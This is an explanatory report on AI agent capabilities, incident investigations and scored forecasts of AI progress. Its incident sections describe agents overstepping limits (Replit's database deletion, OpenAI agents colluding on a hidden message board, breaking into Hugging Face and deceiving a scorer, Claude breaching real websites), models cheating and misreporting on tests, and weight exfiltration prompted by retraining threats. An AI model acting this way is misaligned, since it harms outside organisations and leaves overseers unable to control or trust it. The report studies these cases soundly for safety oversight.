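AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the 50% horizon at under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one.

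The later estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, so it leaves out the slower growth before them. Dropping each model in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result does not depend on any one model. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks over the same period.

Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, because the test was nearly too easy for both models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

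AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task every time too, and success rates became so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what these models can do.

Single tasks also leave out the planning that an attack on an organisation needs. AISI tests this planning with cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which the agent must complete a long series of steps. In 2025 models had rarely got beyond the easier stages of one range. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in three of ten attempts.

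Cheating makes individual scores harder to interpret, because an agent that finds the answer by a forbidden route has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. It may, however, have shown a different skill that concerns security teams just as much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI examined five leading models on hacking tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

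### Defences, cost and the wish to act

AISI's ranges have no defenders, and the agent starts with access to the network. Air and colleagues also left out the firewalls, limits on repeated requests and intrusion detection that a real company would probably have. Both sets of scores therefore overestimate success against a well-protected organisation. These omissions matter less for neglected machines, which an agent that can choose its targets would presumably look for.

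Detection is harder to judge. Installing a copy of a large model means moving more than 100 gigabytes of data and then keeping expensive chips busy, which an owner might notice, although companies that run AI do both every day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an ordinary intrusion, while their agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. Nobody has measured how quickly defenders would notice a spreading model if they were looking for one.

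A copy that doesn't steal its computing power has to pay for it. Renting one data-centre chip at $1 to $2 an hour costs roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year. An agent that can do freelance work might earn that, but it would need customers, a way to be paid and an identity that passes checks. In RepliBench, models persuaded only simulated people to give them money, so the test provides little evidence about whether an agent could support itself for months.

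Agents in these tests also copy themselves or attack because researchers tell them to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication by the end of 2025. Other experiments have produced attempts by giving the model a motive. Air and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had the opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

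That result shows that a motive can arise without an instruction to escape, but the researchers had arranged both the motive and the opportunity, so it does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Agents can also act in ways that testers do not intend. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet during 10 of 122 runs of one AISI hacking test.

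A malicious user can supply the motive, as ChaosGPT's user did in 2023. Refusals offer some protection, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of Palisade's runs. They offer much less when a model's weights are public, because anyone can then train the refusals away. The tests therefore leave out mainly defences and cost when the concern is deliberate misuse, and also motive when the concern is an agent acting on its own initiative.

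### AI research at Anthropic

No sandbox can reproduce an AI company's thousands of chips and months of experiments, so METR sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. The team examined training records, staff surveys and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

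The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, the benchmark index that Naam used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details.

| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
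| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. On the simplest reading of this guess, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI raised this to 1.9 times. People were still doing the research, with a great deal of help from AI, and METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

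Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and said this evidence could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that the hidden case was stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

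METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the hidden evidence, calculated what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra (2026) used a range of two to three times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

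Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making progress two to three times as fast with the same growth in experiments takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimated that each researcher would need to do perhaps ten days' work in a day.

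Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. That agrees with Cotra's figure, but self-reports can be unreliable: programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Thomas Kwa estimated from merged code that the speed-up was only somewhat more than twofold. In Cotra's model, a twofold gain in labour would speed up overall progress by a factor of just 1.2 to 1.3, at or below the bottom of METR's range. Either researchers are gaining much more than Kwa estimated, or the model is wrong, or less of the acceleration is due to AI than METR believes.

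The answer matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI making progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In a securities filing that autumn, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about this risk, partly because it relied on a small survey of how staff used the models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

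## Incident reports of agents acting outside their instructions

In laboratory tests, agents hack and copy themselves because researchers tell them to. Since 2025, users, companies and governments have also reported agents damaging or breaking into real systems without being asked. These cases show how agents behave outside the conditions a test was designed for, but most of the evidence comes from the companies whose agents were involved.

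### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran commands that wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

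Lemkin posted screenshots at the time, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised. Masad also announced that Replit would separate customers' live databases from their development databases.

The cause is less clear. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked for one, and that explanation is not a record of what led to the command. The simplest explanation is that the agent was unreliable in the way AutoGPT's users had complained about, though they had seldom given AutoGPT access to anything valuable.

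### Misuse directed by people

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a largely automated espionage campaign that it had detected in September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work.

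The campaign is evidence of what agents can do for an attacker, but not of disobedience. The operators deceived Claude about their purpose, and it did what they wanted. In the Replit case, the agent did something the person in charge had forbidden. A company can reduce misuse by identifying and banning malicious customers, but those bans don't prevent an agent from exceeding a well-meaning customer's instructions.

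Some cases fall between the two. An agent may have orders to hack one system and attack another instead, as happened in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, described the exercise as measuring the models' maximum hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route counted as failure. But the benchmark's creators estimated that about 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw.

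*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and wrote as they reasoned.

| July 2026 | What the agents did |
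|---|---|
| 8 | An agent with an impossible task started a message board on an internal system that the agents shared. More than 50 others joined within hours. |
| 9 | The agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task, but expected the scoring program to reject flags obtained that way. They began joint projects to deceive it. |
| 10 | One agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. |
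| 11 | Agents became able to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds joined the attack. |
| 12 | Many agents' runs ended at the same time, and the attack faded. |
| 13 | Hugging Face cut off the remaining access. |

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

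The agents had read a research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into another company's servers partly to learn how to defeat that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have cheated successfully within hours of starting the board.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported more than 17,000 recorded events and advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Agents also used a third party's hacked computing account and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

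That later activity fell outside the dates OpenAI set for the inquiry. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published version. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. The investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had deceptively described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless.

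Commenters on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms, and one argued against calling the inquiry independent. The criticism is fair for questions such as how the behaviour arose, which the agreement excluded. It matters less for the main events, since Hugging Face has its own record of the break-in and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it.

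### The Medicare portal

On 24 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying the agent had opened both public and non-public files. The government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, but the investigation was still under way. The headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) mentions three other government systems the agent might have compromised.

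Albanese complained mostly about the delay. The government did not hear of the June breach until September, and he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long". Officials may have been slow as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages showing delays and worries in Canberra.

The statement reported by SBS News describes what the agent accessed, which establishes that the access was unauthorised. It does not describe the task the agent had been given, so it gives little basis for judging why the agent sought that access.

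### Claude on real websites

Anthropic reported several groups of incidents in 2026. In four cases, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed the fourth case, which it found only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

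A similar incident occurred in AISI's hacking test of July 2026, when agents acted against real people and organisations, but here AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was then its standard practice. AISI had asked them to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

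On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases from testing and everyday work at the company. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

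Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can check few of the details. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company stopped giving Claude live internet access in internal evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) adds that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

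### From cases to rates

One well-documented case proves that a behaviour can happen. Estimating how often it happens also requires the number of runs in which it could have happened. Companies have rarely published this number, though Anthropic and AISI provided enough information to show how much the estimated rate depends on which runs are counted.

| Runs searched | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
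| Mythos 5 in one AISI hacking test | 9 of 43 | about 1 in 5 |
| Hacking tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet | 3 in about 141,000 | about 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including many tests unrelated to hacking | 4 in about 481 million | about 1 in 120 million |

None of these figures is the rate at which Claude misbehaves. Many of the 481 million transcripts come from runs in which the agent had no internet access or no reason to attack anything. AISI's test, by contrast, combined an instruction to hack, an open internet connection and disabled safeguards. Even for that test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35% because of chance alone. The counts also use different standards of seriousness.

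In its wider search, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring. But Claude was reviewing Claude's own transcripts, and both stages could have missed an agent that left few traces.

The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack are also not 700 separate cases. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack. They had read the same messages and were mostly copies of one model, so their decisions were far from independent. That percentage measures how readily these agents followed one another, and cannot be used to estimate how many would have attacked alone.

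Rare behaviour still matters when there are enough runs. If an agent does something seriously harmful once in a million runs, a company with ten million runs a day should expect ten such incidents daily, even though a tester who watches a thousand runs will almost certainly see none.

### Why companies' disclosures are hard to compare

Counting published incidents cannot establish whose agents are safest. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look worse for it. Incidents that affect outsiders are also more likely to become public, because the victim may notice. If an agent breaks a rule inside its developer's own systems, usually only the developer can report it.

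Outside investigators face a related problem, since companies decide whether to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had considered whether harsh treatment would discourage such invitations, and that this had influenced their drafting. They stood by their conclusions and took no payment from OpenAI, although it gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000.

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In an earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies monitored those models. METR documented dozens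 more incidents and found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to one company.

### Persistence, scoring and other aims

The first accounts of the Hugging Face attack described agents stealing the benchmark's solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so official solutions would have been little use to them.

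The agents probably took an interest in scoring because they were trying to pass, not out of curiosity, and an impossible task left them no honest way to do so. On this reading, the cause was excessive persistence. Training had rewarded success so strongly that the agents kept looking for a way to pass after they should have stopped and reported failure. The milder cases at Anthropic also fit this explanation, since working around a fee or a tool's limits usually serves the task the user set.

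Persistence explains less well why agents helped one another at their own expense. Some deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers", and one OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had sometimes taught agents to collaborate. The agents may also have treated assignments on the board as legitimate instructions. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

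A mistaken belief may have contributed to Anthropic's break-ins, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the break-ins both to the company's own security failures and to the models, which used motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm for a narrow task. If a model accepts weak evidence that it is in a simulation because that belief lets it continue, its goals are partly responsible for the mistake.

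The most worrying possibility is an agent that pursues its own aim against its user's wishes. Anthropic has produced such behaviour in invented test scenarios, where models protected another model or tried to steer a human colleague, but the real incidents contain little evidence of it. In the Hugging Face transcripts, the agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions, but their written reasoning always described the target as the automatic scorer, not people. They did not appear to disguise that reasoning, so it is somewhat better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

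An experiment with only solvable tasks could help separate these explanations. If agents stopped cheating, impossible tasks would be the main cause. If they continued, or cheated to benefit other agents after passing their own tests, persistence alone would not explain it. The investigators could not run this experiment on the research model because they had no access to it. Their remit also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

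### METR's October review

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting on aims their developers had not intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that safeguards or training had made them safe.

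Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued more broadly that the company's models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. Jurkovic and colleagues considered this "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

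The reviewers' check was relatively light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Company pressure is therefore unlikely to have produced the favourable verdict, though a review based only on that report can't uncover what it omits.

The incidents are compatible with low catastrophic risk. Agents broke into real systems, but known harm was limited, and the Hugging Face attack was noisy enough for the victim to detect. Cotra nevertheless called the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both judgements can be right, because safety that depends on agents' limited ability lasts only until that ability improves. A more capable agent might have the same inclinations and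 hide its actions better.

### What the cases say about the 2023 claims

The incidents strongly support the 2023 claim that agents might act against instructions while working on goals people gave them. They also support part of the argument about power-seeking, because agents collected login details and administrator rights that were useful for passing a test. Unlike ChaosGPT, these agents did not need a user to give them a destructive goal.

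These incidents do not support the prediction that agents would try to keep themselves running. Some Hugging Face agents gave up their own runs, often because they believed they had already been disqualified. This can still be consistent with the theory, which predicts self-preservation only when continuing to run helps an agent reach its goal. The group's success apparently mattered more to these agents than their own runs.

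The cases are also not evidence that agents can sustain and copy themselves outside a laboratory. OpenAI paid for the computing power throughout, and the attack on Hugging Face lost its main coordinators when their runs ended.

The evidence is mixed on the claim that safeguards take years to build. AISI and Anthropic could restrict internet access soon after they found a problem, but detecting problems took longer. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack, and the company still failed to keep its agents separate in July.

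## Dated forecasts compared with what happened

Most of the 2023 warnings gave no date, but a few people in the same debate did, and more did so after METR published a time-horizon chart they could extrapolate. Forecasts from optimists and sceptics can be scored the same way, by counting the months between the predicted date and the date the event happened. A forecast was too fast if the event came later than predicted or still hasn't happened, and too slow if it came sooner. For time horizons, the event is the release of the first model to reach a given length, so the gaps between releases limit how precise any score can be.

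### Ngo's scale of human time

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) made the most detailed forecast of spring 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale to replace this yes-or-no label. A system is a "*t*-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time *t*. A second is enough to answer a trivia question, a minute to blur an image in Photoshop, an hour to do most tasks in an office job, a day to develop a new app and a month to carry out a plan such as founding a start-up. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of measuring AI in terms of human time.

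In May 2023, Ngo judged that AI systems could beat most experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts had one second per task, and were close to doing so at one minute. He thought one-hour systems were "a couple of years off", or about May 2025. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a 50% success rate on METR's software tasks that take people about an hour, so by that measure his forecast was about three months too late. It is unclear whether the forecast was right by Ngo's own definition, because succeeding at half of a set of software tasks is much easier than beating most experts at most kinds of mental work.

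In the comments, nearly two years before METR published a growth rate, Ngo guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, equivalent to doubling every 5.4 months. Ngo called the guess "very haphazard". METR's horizons doubled every 4.9 to 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the version of the test, so the guess was close.

From this rate Ngo concluded that AI would need six or seven more years, until between May 2029 and May 2030, to pursue aims coherently over several days. But GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks of about a work week, according to the November figures that Faisal reported. If finishing such tasks counts, Ngo's forecast was 32 to 44 months too late. Much of the error comes from the starting point, since GPT-4 could handle tasks of several minutes when measured on METR's tasks, not one second.

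Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that growth would start slowly and then accelerate. Ngo expected that models would need a lot of training on long tasks to do them, which takes more computing power and calendar time. Kokotajlo thought that models that had mastered half-hour tasks would need only a little more training for much longer ones, and that they would also speed up AI research. His table put *t* at 100 seconds in 2025, 2,000 seconds in 2026 and infinity in 2027.

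The growth of time horizons sped up. From Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, horizons doubled about every three and a half months, although METR changed its tasks in between. This favours Kokotajlo's forecast that growth would accelerate. It doesn't yet support his forecast that the horizon would become infinite, but the date he gave for that is still a year away.

Ngo also predicted what neural networks would do by the end of 2025, giving each prediction a probability above 50%. Four of the predictions concern agents.

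- They would design, write and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones. This was roughly right. Replit's agent had built Lemkin a working app by July 2025, though with Lemkin directing it.
- They would beat any human at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes. This was too fast by at least six months. Even in June 2026 the best agents failed 15% of OSWorld's tasks, most of which take a person only a few minutes.
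- They would pass the replication tests described in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, but would not be able to copy themselves out of secure servers. The second half held. The first half is hard to score, because the models of 2025 could do most of the separate steps in AISI's similar tests but not an identity check.
- They would cooperate on complex tasks without training in cooperation. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards by May 2026, about five months after the deadline, but their training had sometimes taught them to collaborate.

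Ngo actually expected most items to happen about nine months before their published dates, and added the extra months because other people might judge the results by different standards.

### A million dollars by 2025

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge chats by text and guesses whether the partner is a machine. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, objected that this shows nothing about whether a system can plan (Fortune, 2023). In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

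Suleyman wrote in July 2023 that an AI able to turn $100,000 into $1 million "could be as little as two years away", and listed AutoGPT among the components that already existed. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that two and a half years later he was still calling this the next big milestone to watch for. Read as a forecast for July 2025, his estimate was therefore at least six months too early. Strictly, though, "as little as" gives only the earliest plausible date, so only an earlier success could have proved it wrong.

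The test's results would be hard to interpret. Very few human traders turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so a failure would be weak evidence that an agent can't run an ordinary shop. If thousands of agents tried, a few might succeed by luck.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away, which meant between August 2025 and August 2026. In March 2025 the company gave the US government a later date for "powerful AI", late 2026 or early 2027, according to a Redwood Research post on Anthropic's predictions. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast dates have not yet passed.

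### What forecasters expected in 2025

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gave numbers for near dates. In August 2025, tdo noted that the scenario had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, while the best model scored about 75%. The record was still 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, and it passed 85% by June, so the forecast was six to ten months too early.

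The scenario's curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, and tdo saw no way for a model with eight times that horizon to appear before the year ended. None did. METR's 80% horizons are usually a quarter to a sixth of its 50% horizons, so four hours at 80% corresponds to 16 to 24 hours at 50%. Agents probably reached that level between late March and mid-June 2026, three to six months later than in the scenario.

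By autumn 2026, whether *AI 2027* was on schedule depended on the measure used. Naam's ratios imply that the scenario's 80% horizon had reached about 22 hours by then. The actual horizon estimated from general benchmark scores was 26.7 hours, which would put the scenario on schedule or slightly behind events. A 50% horizon of one work week suggests an 80% horizon of only 7 to 10 hours, which would make the scenario four to six months too fast. In OpenAI's internal data, the 80% horizon was a matter of minutes, so the scenario was too fast by a much larger margin, which cannot yet be estimated in months.

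METR's own extrapolation erred in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That period has not come, but the trend can already be checked. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, a doubling every seven months gives a 40-hour week in about March 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours 18 months earlier. The faster rate that the team had found for 2024's models, a doubling every 143 days, gives March 2027, which was still about six months too late.

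A month of work is two doublings from 40 hours. At the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach it in spring 2027. Even if growth fell back to one doubling every seven months, they would reach it around the end of 2027, before METR's window begins.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt revised an earlier forecast in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was plausible that year, which might have meant an eight-hour task horizon by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Greenblatt therefore cut the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Greenblatt also predicted that task horizons would double roughly every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028.

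Agents reached an eight-hour horizon in February 2026, six months later than in the fast scenario. Growth then outpaced the revised forecast. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's horizon would have produced a work-week horizon between March and July 2027, six to ten months later than agents actually reached it. Greenblatt had also calculated that agents could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028 only if horizons doubled every 96 days, and gave this a probability of about 25%. Horizons have since doubled about every 100 to 115 days. In hindsight, lowering the odds after one modest release looks like an overreaction, although the forecast about automating research still has years to run.

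### The sceptics' dates

Sceptics gave fewer dates, and some of those are too distant to check yet. In one survey the median AI expert gave even odds that AI could automate all human jobs by 2116. In another, the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave even odds of AGI by 2081.

At the start of 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, predicted that agents would attract hype all year but remain far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. He was right about work in general. That October, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of freelance projects acceptably. Whether he was right about programming depends on whether software counts as a very narrow use. Professionals used coding agents every day by the end of the year, but GPT-5 was 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about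 25 minutes.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that agents would need about a decade before they could do the work of an employee or intern. The evidence on whole jobs so far supports his forecast, although it is still early. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had given six models real tasks from its own work, only 13 months after Karpathy's forecast, and that none met its standard for employees.

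One commenter on Ngo's post took a firmer position. The commenter had once spent a month or two working out how to design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and thought such work was "forever beyond LLMs" (large language models) without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Because this forecast has no end date, it can be disproved but never scored as correct.

### Cotra's year-end guess

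In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon on METR's kind of software task at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The previous trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might be speeding up. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

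Interpolating between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra puts the 24-hour mark at about June 2026, six months earlier than the January median forecast. By September, agents had reached the forecast's 80th percentile, three months early. The revised guess may prove slightly too fast, because doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September leads to 100 hours around the end of January 2027.

Cotra also doubted that horizons of several weeks would mean much. A team can often split a month-long project into smaller jobs, whereas an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to share. If agents can divide long projects among themselves in the same way, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for work of almost any size. Agents would then complete month-long tasks sooner than METR's trend line suggests, even if no single agent could do a month of connected work.

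*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, forecast that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

### Which way the errors ran

| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened | Error |
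|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2023: one-hour tasks | about May 2025 | February 2025 | 3 months too slow |
| Ngo, 2023: any ten-minute computer task | end of 2025 | not by June 2026 | at least 6 months too fast |
| Ngo, 2023: several days of coherent work | May 2029 to May 2030 | September 2026 | 32 to 44 months too slow |
| Suleyman, 2023: $1 million test | July 2025 at the earliest | not by January 2026 | at least 6 months too fast |
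| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | February to June 2026 | 6 to 10 months too fast |
| *AI 2027*: 80% horizon of 4 hours | end of 2025 | March to June 2026 | 3 to 6 months too fast |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025: work week, seven-month doubling | March 2028 | September 2026 | 18 months too slow |
| Greenblatt, 2025: work week, 170-day doubling | March to July 2027 | September 2026 | 6 to 10 months too slow |
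| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours | end of 2026 | about June 2026 | 6 months too slow |

Forecasts that extended METR's trend line predicted slower progress than occurred every time, because growth kept accelerating. *AI 2027* assumed an even sharper acceleration and predicted faster progress than occurred, though it was off by less than a year. Forecasts about open-ended work, such as running a shop or beating everyone at routine computer tasks, were also too fast, by margins that are still growing.

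The rows are not independent, because Kwa and colleagues, Greenblatt and Cotra all extrapolated from METR's data. A single surprise in 2026 made all their forecasts too slow, so the misses are closer to one error than to three. The scores would change if METR's newer tasks turned out to be easier for AI than the older ones.

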